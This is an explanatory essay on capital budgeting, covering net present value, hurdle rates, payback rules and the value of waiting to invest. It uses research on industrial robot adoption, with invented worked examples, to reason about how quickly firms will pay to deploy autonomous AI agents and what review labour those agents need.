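# Capital budgeting and the deployment of autonomous AI agents: what robot adoption suggests about pace and oversight

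## What does a firm weigh before it pays for automation?

Capital budgeting is how a firm decides which long-lived investments to fund. A manufacturer that wants to replace hand welding with a robot, for example, estimates what the robot will save, what it will cost and what else the money could fund, then approves or rejects the proposal. Economists have decades of records on how such decisions went for industrial robots, but far less on autonomous AI agents, most of which reached the market only in 2024 and 2025. The robot record is therefore the obvious place to look for clues about how fast agents will spread. The comparison needs some care, though, because robots and agents cost money in different ways.

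### What a robot is, what an agent is, and why firms lag behind both

*Industrial Robots*, published by the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, follows the international standard in defining a robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with three or more programmable axes, either fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform. It is usually an arm that welds, cuts, assembles or stacks. To do its job, the arm also needs a gripper or a torch, fencing or sensors to protect people, something to bring it parts, and a program written for that one job. Engineers call this whole setup a robot cell.

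An autonomous AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out multi-step work with little human direction. It might create files, take actions on the web or delegate to other agents (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026, glossary). It does so through tools that its developers connect to the model, such as memory, a computer interface and web browsers (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

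There is no settled line between ordinary software and an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent products and required each to work with minimal oversight, break a broad goal into smaller ones, change things in its environment instead of only conversing, and handle tasks nobody had specified in detail. The threshold for autonomy was moderate, so a product qualified if it did most of the work alone but still referred critical decisions to its user. A firm that buys an agent therefore often needs its own staff to keep checking, correcting and supervising what the agent does. This review labour is part of the cost of the investment.

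For both robots and AI agents, capability, adoption and wide deployment are separate events. Capability arrives when the machine or software can do the task. Adoption is one firm's decision to pay for it and use it. Wide deployment comes when most of the firms that could use it do, and diffusion is the spread across firms that leads there. In *Innovation and Diffusion*, a survey of the economics, Hall (2004) argues that the rate and manner of diffusion largely determine what a new technology contributes to growth and welfare. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), draw a similar line between inventing AI methods, building products from them and getting people to adopt the products. They argue that each step has its own timescale, and they expected the large economic effects to take decades. The distinction is useful even if that forecast,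 made in April 2025, is wrong. For people who worry about agents doing harm, the time between capability and wide deployment is an oversight window, in which somebody can put rules and safeguards in place.

Firms that decline to buy automation that works usually do so because it costs more than it saves. The clearest numbers come from computer vision, software that interprets images. According to Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI*, firms could technically automate 80% of vision tasks, but only 23% of worker tasks, measured by pay, were both feasible and cheap enough to automate after including the cost of customising a system to each business. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, have since built a more detailed model from 420 vision-related tasks in 263 US occupations and a survey of 3,778 workers and experts. They find that for firms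 acting alone, automation makes economic sense for about 11% of the pay that goes to such tasks.

Improving an AI system from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than making it good, so a firm does best to stop when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. In much of the economic model, that means automating only part of the work and leaving the rest to people.

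Both figures are model estimates, not counts of what firms did, and the two models differ too much for the drop from 23% to 11% to be meaningful. Both are also for firms that pay to develop their own systems. When Li and colleagues let every firm doing the same task share one AI service or agent, the share worth automating rose sharply, because many customers split the fixed cost. The 11% is therefore not a reliable estimate for agents, but there is still a gap between the tasks software can do and the tasks somebody will pay to automate.

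### The arithmetic, with an invented robot cell

A firm's cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders require for funding an investment such as a robot. No market quotes this number. Gormsen and Huber (2025), who collected firms' statements about their rates from calls with analysts, point out in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* that a firm has to estimate it with financial models and a fair amount of judgement. The hurdle rate, also called the discount rate, is the minimum expected return the firm demands from a project. Textbooks set it equal to the cost of capital, but firms on average set it several percentage points higher.

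The rate is there to handle delay. A saving of $90,000 next year is worth less than $90,000 today, since the firm could put today's money to work in the meantime. Dividing by (1 + r) once for each year of delay, where r is the discount rate, converts a future saving into its value today. Net present value adds up the converted savings and subtracts the up-front cost:

NPV = S₁/(1 + r) + S₂/(1 + r)² + … + Sₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ − C

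Here C is the up-front cost, n is the number of years the asset lasts, and each S is one year's saving after running costs such as power and maintenance. If the result is positive, the firm should buy. Saylor Academy's *Net Present Value* gives the example of an airline that does the same calculation before buying an aeroplane, using the plane's revenue in place of the savings.

A hypothetical robot cell costs $300,000, all due before it makes its first part. It then saves $90,000 a year for eight years and is worth nothing at the end. The undiscounted savings total $720,000, but their present value depends heavily on the discount rate, r.

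| Discount rate | Value today of eight years' savings | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | $498,000 | $198,000 |
| 15% | $404,000 | $104,000 |
| 25% | $300,000 | about zero |
| 48% | $179,000 | −$121,000 |

The project's internal rate of return, the discount rate at which its net present value is zero, is about 25%. The OpenStax finance textbook recommends accepting a project if its internal rate of return exceeds the firm's cost of capital. The cell passes this test by a wide margin for a firm whose cost of capital is 9%.

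Many firms would still turn the cell down because they look at the payback period, the time a project's savings take to repay its up-front cost. The cell's payback period is three years and four months, so a firm that insists on two years would reject it. That rule is much stricter than the firm may realise. A $300,000 cell passes only if it saves at least $150,000 a year, and saving that much for eight years gives an annual return of about 48%. The rule is hardest on the equipment that lasts longest. For an asset that lasts only three years, a two-year payback is an annual return of about 23%.

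Finance teachers dislike the payback method because it ignores the time value of money, as OpenStax notes, and every saving after the cut-off, which for the cell means six of its eight years. Firms still use it. *Presidential Address* (Graham, 2022) reports a survey of finance chiefs, mostly at US companies, in 2019 and 2020. Of the firms with revenue above $1 billion, 77% said they always or almost always use net present value, compared with 40% of smaller firms, where payback was far more common. Some of this is due to a lack of time or training. But the same finance chiefs said their company's plans are reliable only about two years ahead, and the payback method makes some sense for a firm in that position. The cell's savings in years three to eight depend on the plant still making the same product in the same volume, so the manager's figure of $90,000 for each of those years was a guess.

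A cautious firm will also ask how much it could recover if its guess turned out wrong. Spending that a firm cannot recover if it abandons the project is a sunk cost. Suppose the arm accounts for $100,000 of the invented cell, which is close to a rule of thumb in the robot trade that the machine makes up a third of the total. The firm might sell the arm second-hand to another plant, but it could not resell the months of engineering that fitted the arm to its own line. That engineering is integration cost, the cost of fitting a robot or an agent to one firm's equipment, data, procedures and safety rules, and nearly all of it is sunk. *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum 2019), a study of Danish firms, models a firm that weighs a sunk cost now against higher profits later and chooses each year whether to adopt robots or wait.

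Accountants separate capital spending, which buys assets that last for years, from operating spending, which covers costs used up in the current period, such as wages and usage fees. The category doesn't affect whether a project is worthwhile, but it can affect who has to approve it. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a study of how companies distribute money internally, finds that headquarters must approve major investments at nearly all firms. Many finance chiefs in the study also report that divisional managers skew their forecasts to win a larger share of the budget, and that headquarters responds by raising hurdle rates. A plant manager with an honest forecast of $90,000 a year then has to meet a hurdle rate that was raised because other managers skew theirs.

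### No money, or nothing worth buying?

People often say that a firm "can't afford" to automate, and the phrase covers two situations with different remedies.

In one situation, the project is worth doing but the firm lacks the money. Suppose the firm has $300,000 to invest this year, cannot borrow more, and has a second proposal that returns 30%. It funds that proposal instead of the robot cell, though the cell would also have made it richer. Easier credit or a leasing company would get the cell built. In the other situation, the firm has plenty of money but the project doesn't pay. Suppose the same cell goes into a plant that runs half the volume, so it saves $45,000 a year instead of $90,000. At 9%, those savings are worth $249,000 today, which is $51,000 less than the cell costs. A loan at the firm's usual rate would not make the cell worth buying; it would have to cost less or do more.

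Surveys suggest that firms often pass up worthwhile projects because they lack resources, counting management time as well as cash. In a 2017 poll that Graham reports, only one company in five said it accepts every project whose expected return exceeds its hurdle rate. Finance chiefs' reasons for setting high hurdle rates included limits on funding and management time. A firm may have the cash for a robot project, for example, but the only engineer who could run it may be busy until next spring.

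Differences between firms, like the one between the full-volume plant and the half-volume plant, are enough to explain why the share of firms using a technology usually traces an S over time. If the price of the cell falls a little every year, only the busier plants buy at $300,000, and the half-volume plant buys once the price drops below $249,000. If most plants have middling volume and a few are very busy or nearly idle, the share with a robot rises slowly at first, then quickly as the price falls far enough for the middling plants to buy, and levels off when only the least busy plants remain. Humlum got this result from Danish data. A smoothly falling cost of adoption and a bell-shaped spread of productivity across firms together produced an S-curve. Economists have another explanation that produces the same shape, in which firms wait until they learn from earlier users that the technology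 works. The curve alone therefore can't show whether price or lack of information is slowing adoption. A low share in the early years is also weak evidence of where a technology will end up, because technologies that later spread widely can start as slowly as those that fail.

A firm that buys robots pays before it saves, can't recover much of what it paid, and can't forecast well the savings that arrive over the following years. Humlum needed large adoption costs to explain why only 31% of Danish manufacturers had robots almost 30 years after they arrived, even though the average adopter's sales rose by a fifth.

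A high hurdle rate deters investment when a firm must pay well before it saves. Suppose the maker of the invented cell offered it for no money down and $60,000 a year, cancellable at any time. For a firm with a 9% hurdle rate, this is a worse deal than buying, since $300,000 spread over eight years at 9% comes to about $54,000 a year. But the firm with the two-year payback rule, which refused to buy, can now accept, because it keeps $30,000 a year from the first year and has no outlay to recover. Renting an agent by the month is much more like renting the cell than buying it. If the fee were the only cost, the slow history of robot adoption would be a poor guide to agents. But as with a robot, someone has to do setup work before the savings begin, in this case connecting the agent to the firm's data, rewriting procedures around it and testing it. The more of this work an agent requires, the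 more the history of robot adoption applies.

Firms may also hold back for reasons largely unrelated to when they have to pay. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies the risks that agents create as a leading bottleneck to their adoption. A firm that fears an agent will delete its records or pay the wrong supplier has to subtract the expected loss from each year's savings, and renting the agent by the month does not reduce that loss.

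## How high a return do firms demand?

The hypothetical robot cell was clearly worth buying at a hurdle rate of 9%, still profitable at 15%, and only broke even at 25%. The decision to buy therefore depends heavily on which rate real firms use. Firms rarely disclose their hurdle rates in their accounts, so researchers have to survey finance chiefs or collect the rates that managers mention to investors.

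### About 15%, for money that costs about 9%

Graham surveyed finance chiefs, mostly at US companies, in March 2019. Their hurdle rates averaged 15% and their cost of capital averaged 9%. The gap had been about six points for at least two decades, and Graham found a gap in every industry. In a 2017 Duke University poll of US finance chiefs, the mean hurdle rate was somewhat lower, at 13.6%.

An older survey gave almost the same answer as Graham's. *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* (Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues, 2016) matched finance chiefs' answers to company records and found that firms' discount rates averaged twice their cost of capital. Mante's (2017) digest of the study, which has the same title, reports 127 firms, a mean rate of 15.1% and a median of 15.0%. The researchers also asked for figures they could check, such as sales, and 97% of the responses agreed with the companies'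 published data. But the survey dates from 2003, as *Sticky Discount Rates* (Fukui, Gormsen and Huber, 2024) notes.

Gormsen and Huber used transcripts of analyst calls instead of surveys. They found about 7,000 statements of a discount rate or a cost of capital, from 3,000 firms in 20 countries. The discount rates were on average three percentage points above the cost of capital. Among US firms, the gap grew from three points in 2002 to five in 2020, which is close to Graham's six. Managers seem to have meant what they said, since firms that raised their discount rate invested less the following year, and firms with higher discount rates later earned higher returns on new projects. But the firms are large and listed, so the transcripts are a poor guide to the discount rates a family-owned machine shop would use.

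Part of the gap arises because some firms leave headquarters' overheads out of a project's costs and raise the hurdle rate to compensate, as Fukui and colleagues explain. Their stated rate is therefore higher than the return they require. Past surveys have also differed in whether they asked about a rate for the whole firm, for one division or for tax allowances, so it is risky to compare an average from the 1990s with one from 2019. This is a good reason to prefer the call transcripts, which follow the same firm over time.

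A hurdle rate between 12% and 15% remains a fair assumption for a large US firm, despite the results of the newest survey. In October 2025 the Association for Financial Professionals, a trade body for corporate treasurers and finance staff, polled 295 practitioners around the world. It found that 62% of their organisations use their calculated cost of capital as the hurdle rate, as textbooks recommend, and 38% set it higher (AFP, 2026). But firms that use their calculated cost of capital may be overestimating it. In the 2003 survey, 74% of firms also said that their discount rate was their cost of capital, yet the average rate was about double what the researchers calculated from market data.

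### Why firms add a margin

One reason is that forecasts go wrong more often than forecasters expect. In early 2019, Graham asked finance chiefs for a revenue figure they saw only a 10% chance of falling below. A year later, 28% of the US firms had fallen below theirs, although the economy had grown about as fast as economists predicted. If a manager's forecasts are that unreliable, a project forecast to return 15% can fall somewhat short and still earn the 9% its funding costs.

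A cautious finance chief has even more reason to do this with agent projects, since few firms have a record of earlier ones to check the forecast against. But raising the hurdle rate is only one way to allow for the risk. AFP's *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents test pessimistic scenarios, 52% build financial cushions into their projections and 48% raise the hurdle rate. These shares total well over 100%, so many firms do more than one, and some probably count the same risk twice. If a firm cuts an agent's expected savings by 20% to be safe and then discounts three years of them at 15% instead of 9%, the two precautions together lower the present value of the savings by 28%.

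Gormsen and Huber found larger gaps at firms with little competition, unusual risks of their own, or financial or organisational constraints. The competition result makes sense because a firm with weak rivals can turn down a profitable project without losing customers to a rival that takes it. A high hurdle can also reflect the value of waiting, as Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan argue in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*.

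### Firms seldom change the rate

Most finance departments revise their estimate of the cost of capital every year, but they seldom change the hurdle rate. Fukui and colleagues found that only about 15% of firms changed their discount rate over a year and a half, and about 40% over five years. In 2021 and 2022, expected inflation and the cost of capital each rose by roughly one percentage point, but the average discount rate hardly changed.

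Over longer periods the discount rate follows the cost of capital, but how closely is less clear. Gormsen and Huber write in their summary that the adjustment is close to one-to-one beyond five years, so a one-point fall in the cost of capital would eventually lower the discount rate by about a point. Their graph shows a change of only about 0.6 points, even for observations twelve or more years apart. The estimates in *Sticky Discount Rates*, which use an extended version of the same data, fit the text better than the graph. Over four years, a one-point change in expected inflation moved the discount rate by about 0.3 points, and a one-point change in the cost of capital after inflation moved it by about 0.6. Both effects grew by roughly 0.1 points a year, which would bring them to about one-to-one within a decade. The margins of error are wide, so the true long-run figure could well be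 lower. The disagreement hardly matters for decisions about agents in the next two years, because both works find almost no adjustment over so short a period.

Some of this inertia is deliberate. An executive told Graham that the hurdle rate was "sacred" at her company because a fixed number let mid-level employees make decisions without debating it each time. Another firm kept its rate at 17% for decades before cutting it by four points in 2015. Fukui and colleagues suggest that a fixed rate also prevents internal power struggles and restrains managers who want to build empires. They calculate that keeping the rate fixed costs a firm about 5% of its value, which is a plausible price for avoiding those problems. *Why Are Investment Hurdle Rates So Sticky?*, by Edwards and Lane, describes Australian firms whose hurdle rates also stayed high while interest rates fell. One proposed explanation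 is that managers see no connection between interest rates and the returns on the projects open to them.

About half of the organisations in the AFP survey say they adjust their hurdle rates for market volatility, geopolitical risk or new regulation. This seems to conflict with the finding that most firms leave their rates unchanged for five years, but the two findings may concern different projects. One practitioner told AFP that their firm holds the rate steady for small and medium-sized investments, to make them easier to compare, and adjusts it for acquisitions and extremely large projects. Such a firm would judge a single agent project at its ordinary rate. Another finance leader said that new products tend to carry higher rates, so a firm that treats agents as a new line of business might demand a higher return than usual.

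### Payback rules and small firms

Small firms are less likely than large ones to use a discount rate, and 66% of the small firms in Graham's survey always or almost always use the payback period. Among firms that estimate their cost of equity, the return shareholders require, 29% of small ones usually use the standard textbook model, compared with 83% of large ones. Small firms often keep the same estimate for many years.

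Large firms use payback too. The share that use it always or almost always rose from 46% in a 2001 survey to 64% in a later one. Most large firms also calculate net present value, so a project may have to pass both tests.

Payback rules are hard for robot projects to meet and fairly easy for agent projects. Suppose an agent project costs $40,000 to set up and then saves $30,000 a year for three years, net of usage fees and pay for the staff who review the agent's work. These figures, like the robot cell's, are invented. The project repays its setup cost in 16 months, within the two-year limit that the robot cell missed.

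Firms' planning habits also favour short projects. In 2018, finance chiefs said they could plan reliably two years ahead, and recalled that five years earlier they could plan about three years ahead. Over the same five years, the expected life of their new projects fell by one to two years.

### The rate matters less for short projects

High hurdle rates hold back investment. Gormsen and Huber report that by 2019 US firms had accumulated an investment shortfall, relative to a standard economic model, equal to 20% of the country's capital stock. The growing gap between discount rates and the cost of capital accounts for much of this shortfall.

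A higher hurdle rate reduces a project's value more when the savings last longer, because discounting compounds. The table uses the robot cell's saving of $90,000 a year and compares the results at Graham's average cost of capital and at his average hurdle rate.

| Years of savings | Value today at 9% | Value today at 15% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $83,000 | $78,000 | 5% |
| 3 | $228,000 | $205,000 | 10% |
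| 5 | $350,000 | $302,000 | 14% |
| 8 | $498,000 | $404,000 | 19% |
| 15 | $725,000 | $526,000 | 27% |

At the higher rate, a three-year project loses about half as much of its value as an eight-year one. The agent project's net present value falls from $36,000 to $28,000, and at 25% it would still be $19,000. The project's internal rate of return is about 55%, far above any average hurdle rate in the surveys.

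The reduction would also be 10% if the agent saved 10% less than forecast. An error of that size is easy to make when nobody knows how many hours staff will spend checking the agent's work. For a three-year agent project, the finance department would do better to spend its time forecasting savings than choosing between 9% and 15%.

The hurdle rate could matter more if the savings start later or the up-front cost is larger. If the firm pays for the set-up and then waits an extra year for the savings to begin, raising the rate from 9% to 15% cuts their present value by nearly 15% instead of 10%. A larger up-front cost leaves less profit to absorb a fall in the value of the savings. If the set-up cost $70,000 instead of $40,000, the agent project would pass at 9% and fail at 15%.

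Whatever the discount rate, a project with a shorter life has to save more each year to recover its cost. To recover $40,000 at 9%, a project has to save about $7,200 a year if it lasts eight years and $15,800 a year if it lasts three. If a new AI model forced the firm to redo the set-up after one year, the agent project would have cost $40,000 and saved only $30,000, so it would lose money even at a discount rate of zero.

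### Why lower interest rates would do little soon

If the cost of capital fell by two points and a firm immediately cut its hurdle rate from 15% to 13%, eight years of equal annual savings would be worth 7% more, and three years only 3% more. Few marginal agent projects would become worthwhile, and most firms wouldn't cut the rate within two years anyway.

Finance chiefs' own explanations also suggest that interest rates have little effect on investment. When Graham asked why capital spending in 2019 had differed from the plan, they mostly cited profits and demand. Half of the firms that had spent less than planned named current profits as a main reason. Finance chiefs may have had less reason to think about interest rates that year because rates were low, but Duke surveys between 2004 and 2014 also found investment insensitive to interest rates.

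Cheaper credit could still help firms that are short of cash, and it could give firms more reason to expand by raising demand for their products.

Inflation may influence these decisions more than interest rates do. A firm's savings on wages grow as wages grow, while its hurdle rate stays the same. In the first quarter of 2026, finance chiefs surveyed by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta expected average wages to rise by about 4% a year, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026). If the robot cell's savings grew at that pace, they would be worth $452,000 discounted at 15%, compared with $404,000 if they stayed level. The three-year agent project's savings would be worth only about 4% more. By the second quarter, inflation had become finance chiefs' most pressing concern, the Richmond Fed's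 *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026) reports. In past data, Fukui and colleagues found that when expected inflation was a percentage point higher, firms that rarely change their discount rate had investment rates about three points higher relative to other firms in the same country.

### Firms may run out of managers before money

Jagannathan and colleagues found that firms with high hurdle rates had strong balance sheets, little debt and plenty of cash, but were short of qualified managers and staff. The researchers infer that these firms turn down profitable projects to keep their people free for better ones later. Firms that were short of money had rates closer to their cost of capital, according to Mante.

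The evidence is a correlation across firms, and the call transcripts support only part of it. Gormsen and Huber also found larger gaps at firms with organisational constraints, but financially constrained firms had larger gaps too. The 2017 Duke poll offers more direct evidence. In it, 51% of US finance chiefs said a shortage of management time and expertise stopped them from pursuing every project that beat the hurdle rate, while 38% named a shortage of funding and 32% a shortage of employees.

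A high hurdle rate is a crude way to ration managers' time, because it is based on a project's return on money and ignores the hours the project takes. The invented agent project, with a return of 55% on a small outlay, would pass almost any hurdle but would still have to wait until the people needed to carry it out were available.

Suppose the firm has one engineer who can handle automation. The robot cell would take the engineer six months and is worth $198,000 at 9%, or $33,000 a month. The agent project would take three months and is worth $36,000, or $12,000 a month. The firm should build the cell first, though it costs more than seven times as much up front. If several other projects also earn more than $12,000 for each month of the engineer's time, the agent project could wait for years, even at a firm with plenty of cash and a low hurdle rate.

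A firm whose staff lack the time to set up an agent could pay a consultant to do it, but somebody inside the firm would still have to decide which records the agent may change and who answers for its mistakes. A shortage of staff is also a reason to automate. The Richmond Fed reports that in the first quarter of 2026, finance chiefs listed the quality and availability of labour among their top concerns, and about a quarter of the firms investing in equipment did so at least partly to rely less on labour.

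How long firms wait to start agent projects will therefore depend heavily on how much skilled time each one takes to set up. If better tools cut the engineer's work on the invented project from three months to one, the project would earn $36,000 for that month of the engineer's time and move ahead of the robot cell, even if the hurdle rate and the price of the agent stayed the same.

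## When does it pay a firm to wait?

A firm may be better off delaying a profitable project even when it has the money and an engineer free to start. Net present value compares building now with never building, but most firms can also build later. The value of waiting is what a firm gains by postponing an irreversible purchase until it knows more or the price has fallen.

### The cost of committing too early

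In an example from Pindyck's (1990) *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, a firm can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100, so the net present value is $300 and under the usual rule the firm should build.

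If the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has risen, and that plan is worth $386 today. The extra $86 comes entirely from the case where the price falls, in which a firm that built at once loses $200 and one that waited loses nothing. If the price rises, the firm that waited ends up $27 worse off, because it missed a year's sales but kept its $800 for a year longer. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the $200 saving outweighs the $27 loss.

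The $27 would be the same if the price rose to $250 instead of $150. So a firm considering an agent has reason to wait because the project might fail, but not because it might succeed beyond expectations. Waiting must also cost little enough to be worthwhile. Pindyck calculates that the firm should build at once if the factory cost less than $642.

### How much more than its cost should a project be worth?

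In the widget example, all the uncertainty ends after a year. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) solves the harder problem of when to invest if the uncertainty never ends. Pindyck, who later wrote the standard textbook on the subject with Avinash Dixit, derives the same rule with the mathematics used to price stock options.

The project costs an amount I, which the firm cannot recover, and would be worth V if the firm built it today. V changes randomly over time, and its volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The firm can build whenever it likes, so it has to choose a threshold, C, and build the first time V reaches C.

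A higher threshold brings a larger profit, C − I, but the firm will probably wait longer for it. One dollar received on the day V first reaches C is worth (V/C)^b today, where b is a number greater than 1. The plan as a whole is therefore worth

(C − I) × (V/C)^b

and the threshold that makes this as large as possible is

C = I × b/(b − 1).

Since b is greater than 1, the factor b/(b − 1) is too, and the firm should hold out for more than the project costs. The value of b is the positive solution of

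½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

Here r is the risk-free interest rate and δ is the payout rate, which is the return investors require from the project minus the growth they expect in V. It is what the firm gives up each year by waiting, as a share of the project's value. If r and δ are both 4%, the middle term disappears. With volatility of 20%, σ² is 0.04, which leaves b(b − 1) = 2. Then b is 2 and the factor is also 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

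The factor changes a good deal with the assumptions. The table keeps the interest rate at 4%.

| Volatility | Payout rate | Value needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 4% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 9% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.1 |

The invented robot cell costs $300,000 and is worth $498,000 at a discount rate of 9%. With a factor of 2, the firm would wait until the cell was worth $600,000. But that factor assumes a payout rate of 4%, so if investors require 9%, the cell's value must grow by 5% a year on average. If a cell built next year would on average be worth no more than one built today, the payout rate is the full 9%. Then b is 4, the threshold is $400,000, and the firm should build now. The doubling that people often quote from this literature applies to projects that lose little by being postponed.

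A firm doesn't need to get the threshold exactly right. McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, calculates how much a firm loses by choosing the wrong one. With a discount rate of 12% and volatility of 30%, the best time to invest is when the project's value reaches 1.63 times its cost, but any threshold from 1.35 to 2.12 times preserves at least 90% of the option's value. The worst choice is to invest as soon as value equals cost. Firms usually lose less by waiting too long than by investing too soon, partly because the model assumes the opportunity never expires.

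### Are high hurdle rates a way of waiting?

Few managers solve equations for b, but Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan argue that a high hurdle rate can have some of the same effect. A firm that adds a margin to its cost of capital rejects projects that are worth only slightly more than they cost, and it can still take them up later.

The size of the margin is plausible. For an eight-year asset with level savings, requiring a value of one and a third times the cost implies a required return of about 17%, not far above the average hurdle rate in the surveys. McDonald tested two rules on projects with widely varying risk and growth: a flat 20% hurdle rate and a requirement that value reach 1.5 times cost. Both generally captured at least half of the option's value, and often as much as 90%. Margins are also larger at firms with little competition, which fits the argument.

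The option to wait explains less well why firms seldom change their hurdle rates, because the value of waiting rises and falls with uncertainty. A single company-wide rate is also a poor substitute for the rule when assets have different lives. The same margin of one third equals a 12% return on an asset that lasts for ever, 17% on one that lasts eight years and 27% on one that lasts three. A firm that applies 15% to everything may be too strict with its buildings and too lenient with a three-year software project whose set-up cost is sunk. The option to wait probably explains some of the margin, alongside unreliable forecasts and a shortage of managers.

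### When the price is falling

A firm can have good reason to wait even if it knows exactly what will happen. Suppose a machine costs I today and would save S a year for as long as the firm wants it. Its price falls by a fraction g each year, and the firm's discount rate is r. By waiting a year, the firm earns rI on the money it has kept and pays gI less for the machine, but it loses a year's saving, S. The firm should therefore buy once S reaches (r + g)I.

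With r at 10% and g at 30%, S has to reach 40% of the price, a payback period of 2.5 years. Here the firm is right to ignore the savings after the cut-off, because it will get them whether it buys now or next year, and waiting would lose only the coming year's saving.

So a short payback rule can make sense when a technology is improving fast, but that doesn't justify the two-year rules firms apply to robots. The full cost of a typical spot-welding robot in the US car industry fell by only about 3% a year between 2005 and 2014. At that pace, with the same 10% discount rate, a firm should accept a payback of up to about seven and a half years. A two-year rule would make sense only if the cost were falling by 40% a year.

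The amount (r + g)I is also the yearly rent at which a supplier would break even, since the supplier has to cover interest and the machine's loss of value. If the firm rents, the supplier bears the risk of falling prices. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, reach a similar rule for an investment that the firm can completely undo. Under their rule, the firm should invest as soon as the cash flow covers the investment's opportunity cost, as defined by the economist Dale Jorgenson.

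### Why firms keep workers when robots are cheaper

Firms can also automate part of a job and leave the rest to people. Fornino and Manera (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, model a task in which robots can fully replace workers and cost less for the same output. The firms still keep some workers, because demand for their products fluctuates and they can hire and dismiss people immediately. Installing or removing robots is expensive, and the cost rises more than proportionally with the number installed or removed at once.

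A robot saves wages only while there is work for it to do. If it would save $30,000 in a full year but the plant needs the extra capacity for only three months, it saves $7,500, and the firm may do better to hire temporary staff. Fornino and Manera prove that if firms could adjust their stock of robots at no extra cost, robots would do all the work, however much demand fluctuated. If adjusting the stock is costly enough, some human work survives even when the robots themselves are free. Their example is Tesla, which struggled for months to automate production of its Model 3 and then hired thousands of workers to clear the backlog.

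Fornino and Manera fitted the model to US manufacturing data from 2010 to 2014. In the car industry, the estimated adjustment costs were about 3.3 times the purchase price of the robots. They set these costs high enough to reproduce how little robot use responded to falling prices, so that match is not evidence for the model. Separate industry figures for welding robots are better evidence, because they give a similar ratio of about 3.0. In the fitted model, job losses depend much more on how productive robots are relative to workers than on how cheap they are. A 70% cut in the purchase price eliminates only 0.11% of manufacturing jobs, and a 70% cut in adjustment costs eliminates about 1%, but a 70% fall in workers' productivity relative to robots eliminates about 20%.

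### Waiting for a tax to expire

Humlum used the model of Danish manufacturers to simulate a 30% tax on the cost of adopting robots, starting in 2019. With no tax, 58% of manufacturers have robots by 2029. A permanent tax lowers the share to 53%, and a tax that lasts only ten years lowers it to 50%. The temporary tax has the larger effect while it lasts because firms postpone adoption until it expires. Afterwards, adoption is faster than it would have been without a tax.

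The delay also reduces tax revenue. If firms had not changed their plans, the temporary tax would have raised 63% more than it did, and the permanent one 11% more. These results come from a simulation in which firms know future adoption costs exactly, so the extra three percentage points of delay are not a forecast for real managers. But when a 30% tax ends, the cost of adoption drops by 23%, and a firm that expected a price cut of that size on a known date, for any reason, would have the same incentive to wait.

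Uncertainty about policy can have a similar effect. Pindyck suggests that stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives or lower interest rates. A firm that doesn't know who will be liable for an agent's mistakes in two years has a reason to postpone any spending it couldn't recover.

### How much of this applies to agents?

McDonald and Siegel (1982) note in an early draft of their paper that waiting would have no value if a firm could always recover its costs. A monthly subscription to an agent comes close to that, because the firm can cancel it. If the supplier moves to a better underlying model or lowers the fee, the firm benefits without a new purchase. The firm should therefore subscribe as soon as a month's savings exceed a month's costs.

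Renting also weakens the flexibility advantage that protects workers in Fornino and Manera's model. A firm can run ten copies of an agent in a busy week and none the week after, which is quicker than hiring and dismissing temporary staff. It might use agents for peaks in demand even if its own employees are cheaper in an ordinary week. The need for review limits this flexibility, because ten copies produce ten times as much work as one, and people who know the business have to check it.

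Custom integration can again give a firm reason to wait. The invented agent project costs $40,000 to set up and saves $30,000 a year. Suppose a new model, due in a year, will halve the set-up cost. If today's set-up will also work with the new model, the firm should start now, because the extra set-up cost is $24,000 at the end of the year, counting interest at 10%, and the project will have saved $30,000 by then. If instead the supplier retires the old model and the set-up doesn't work with its replacement, the firm should wait, because starting now would lose it $10,000 in the first year, before interest, and it would then have to pay another $20,000 to set up the new model.

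Whether a firm should wait depends on how much of the work of setting up an agent would survive a change of model. Cleaned-up records, access rules and written procedures probably would. Instructions tuned to one model may not, and the firm will have to repeat at least some of its testing. A firm can do the durable work first and put off the rest.

The option models also assume that a firm learns what it needs to know just by letting time pass, as the widget maker learns next year's price. A firm that waits a year will find out what next year's agents cost and what they can do in general. But it has to try an agent to learn how many hours its staff would spend correcting the agent's work on the firm's records. For this kind of uncertainty, a small pilot with little sunk cost is often better than waiting.

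### Rivals and experience

A firm with competitors may not be able to wait long. Pindyck notes that the payout rate can include the losses a firm suffers when competitors enter or expand while it waits. If these losses raise the rate from 4% to 20%, the required value in the table falls from twice the cost to 1.1 times. McDonald and Siegel consider a firm whose new product could become worthless at any moment because somebody else makes a cheaper or more sophisticated version. For a given value today, the greater this risk, the smaller the margin the firm should wait for. A company that plans to sell a service built on agents faces this risk. It therefore has more reason to hurry than a company that wants agents to process its own invoices, since those will still need processing next year.

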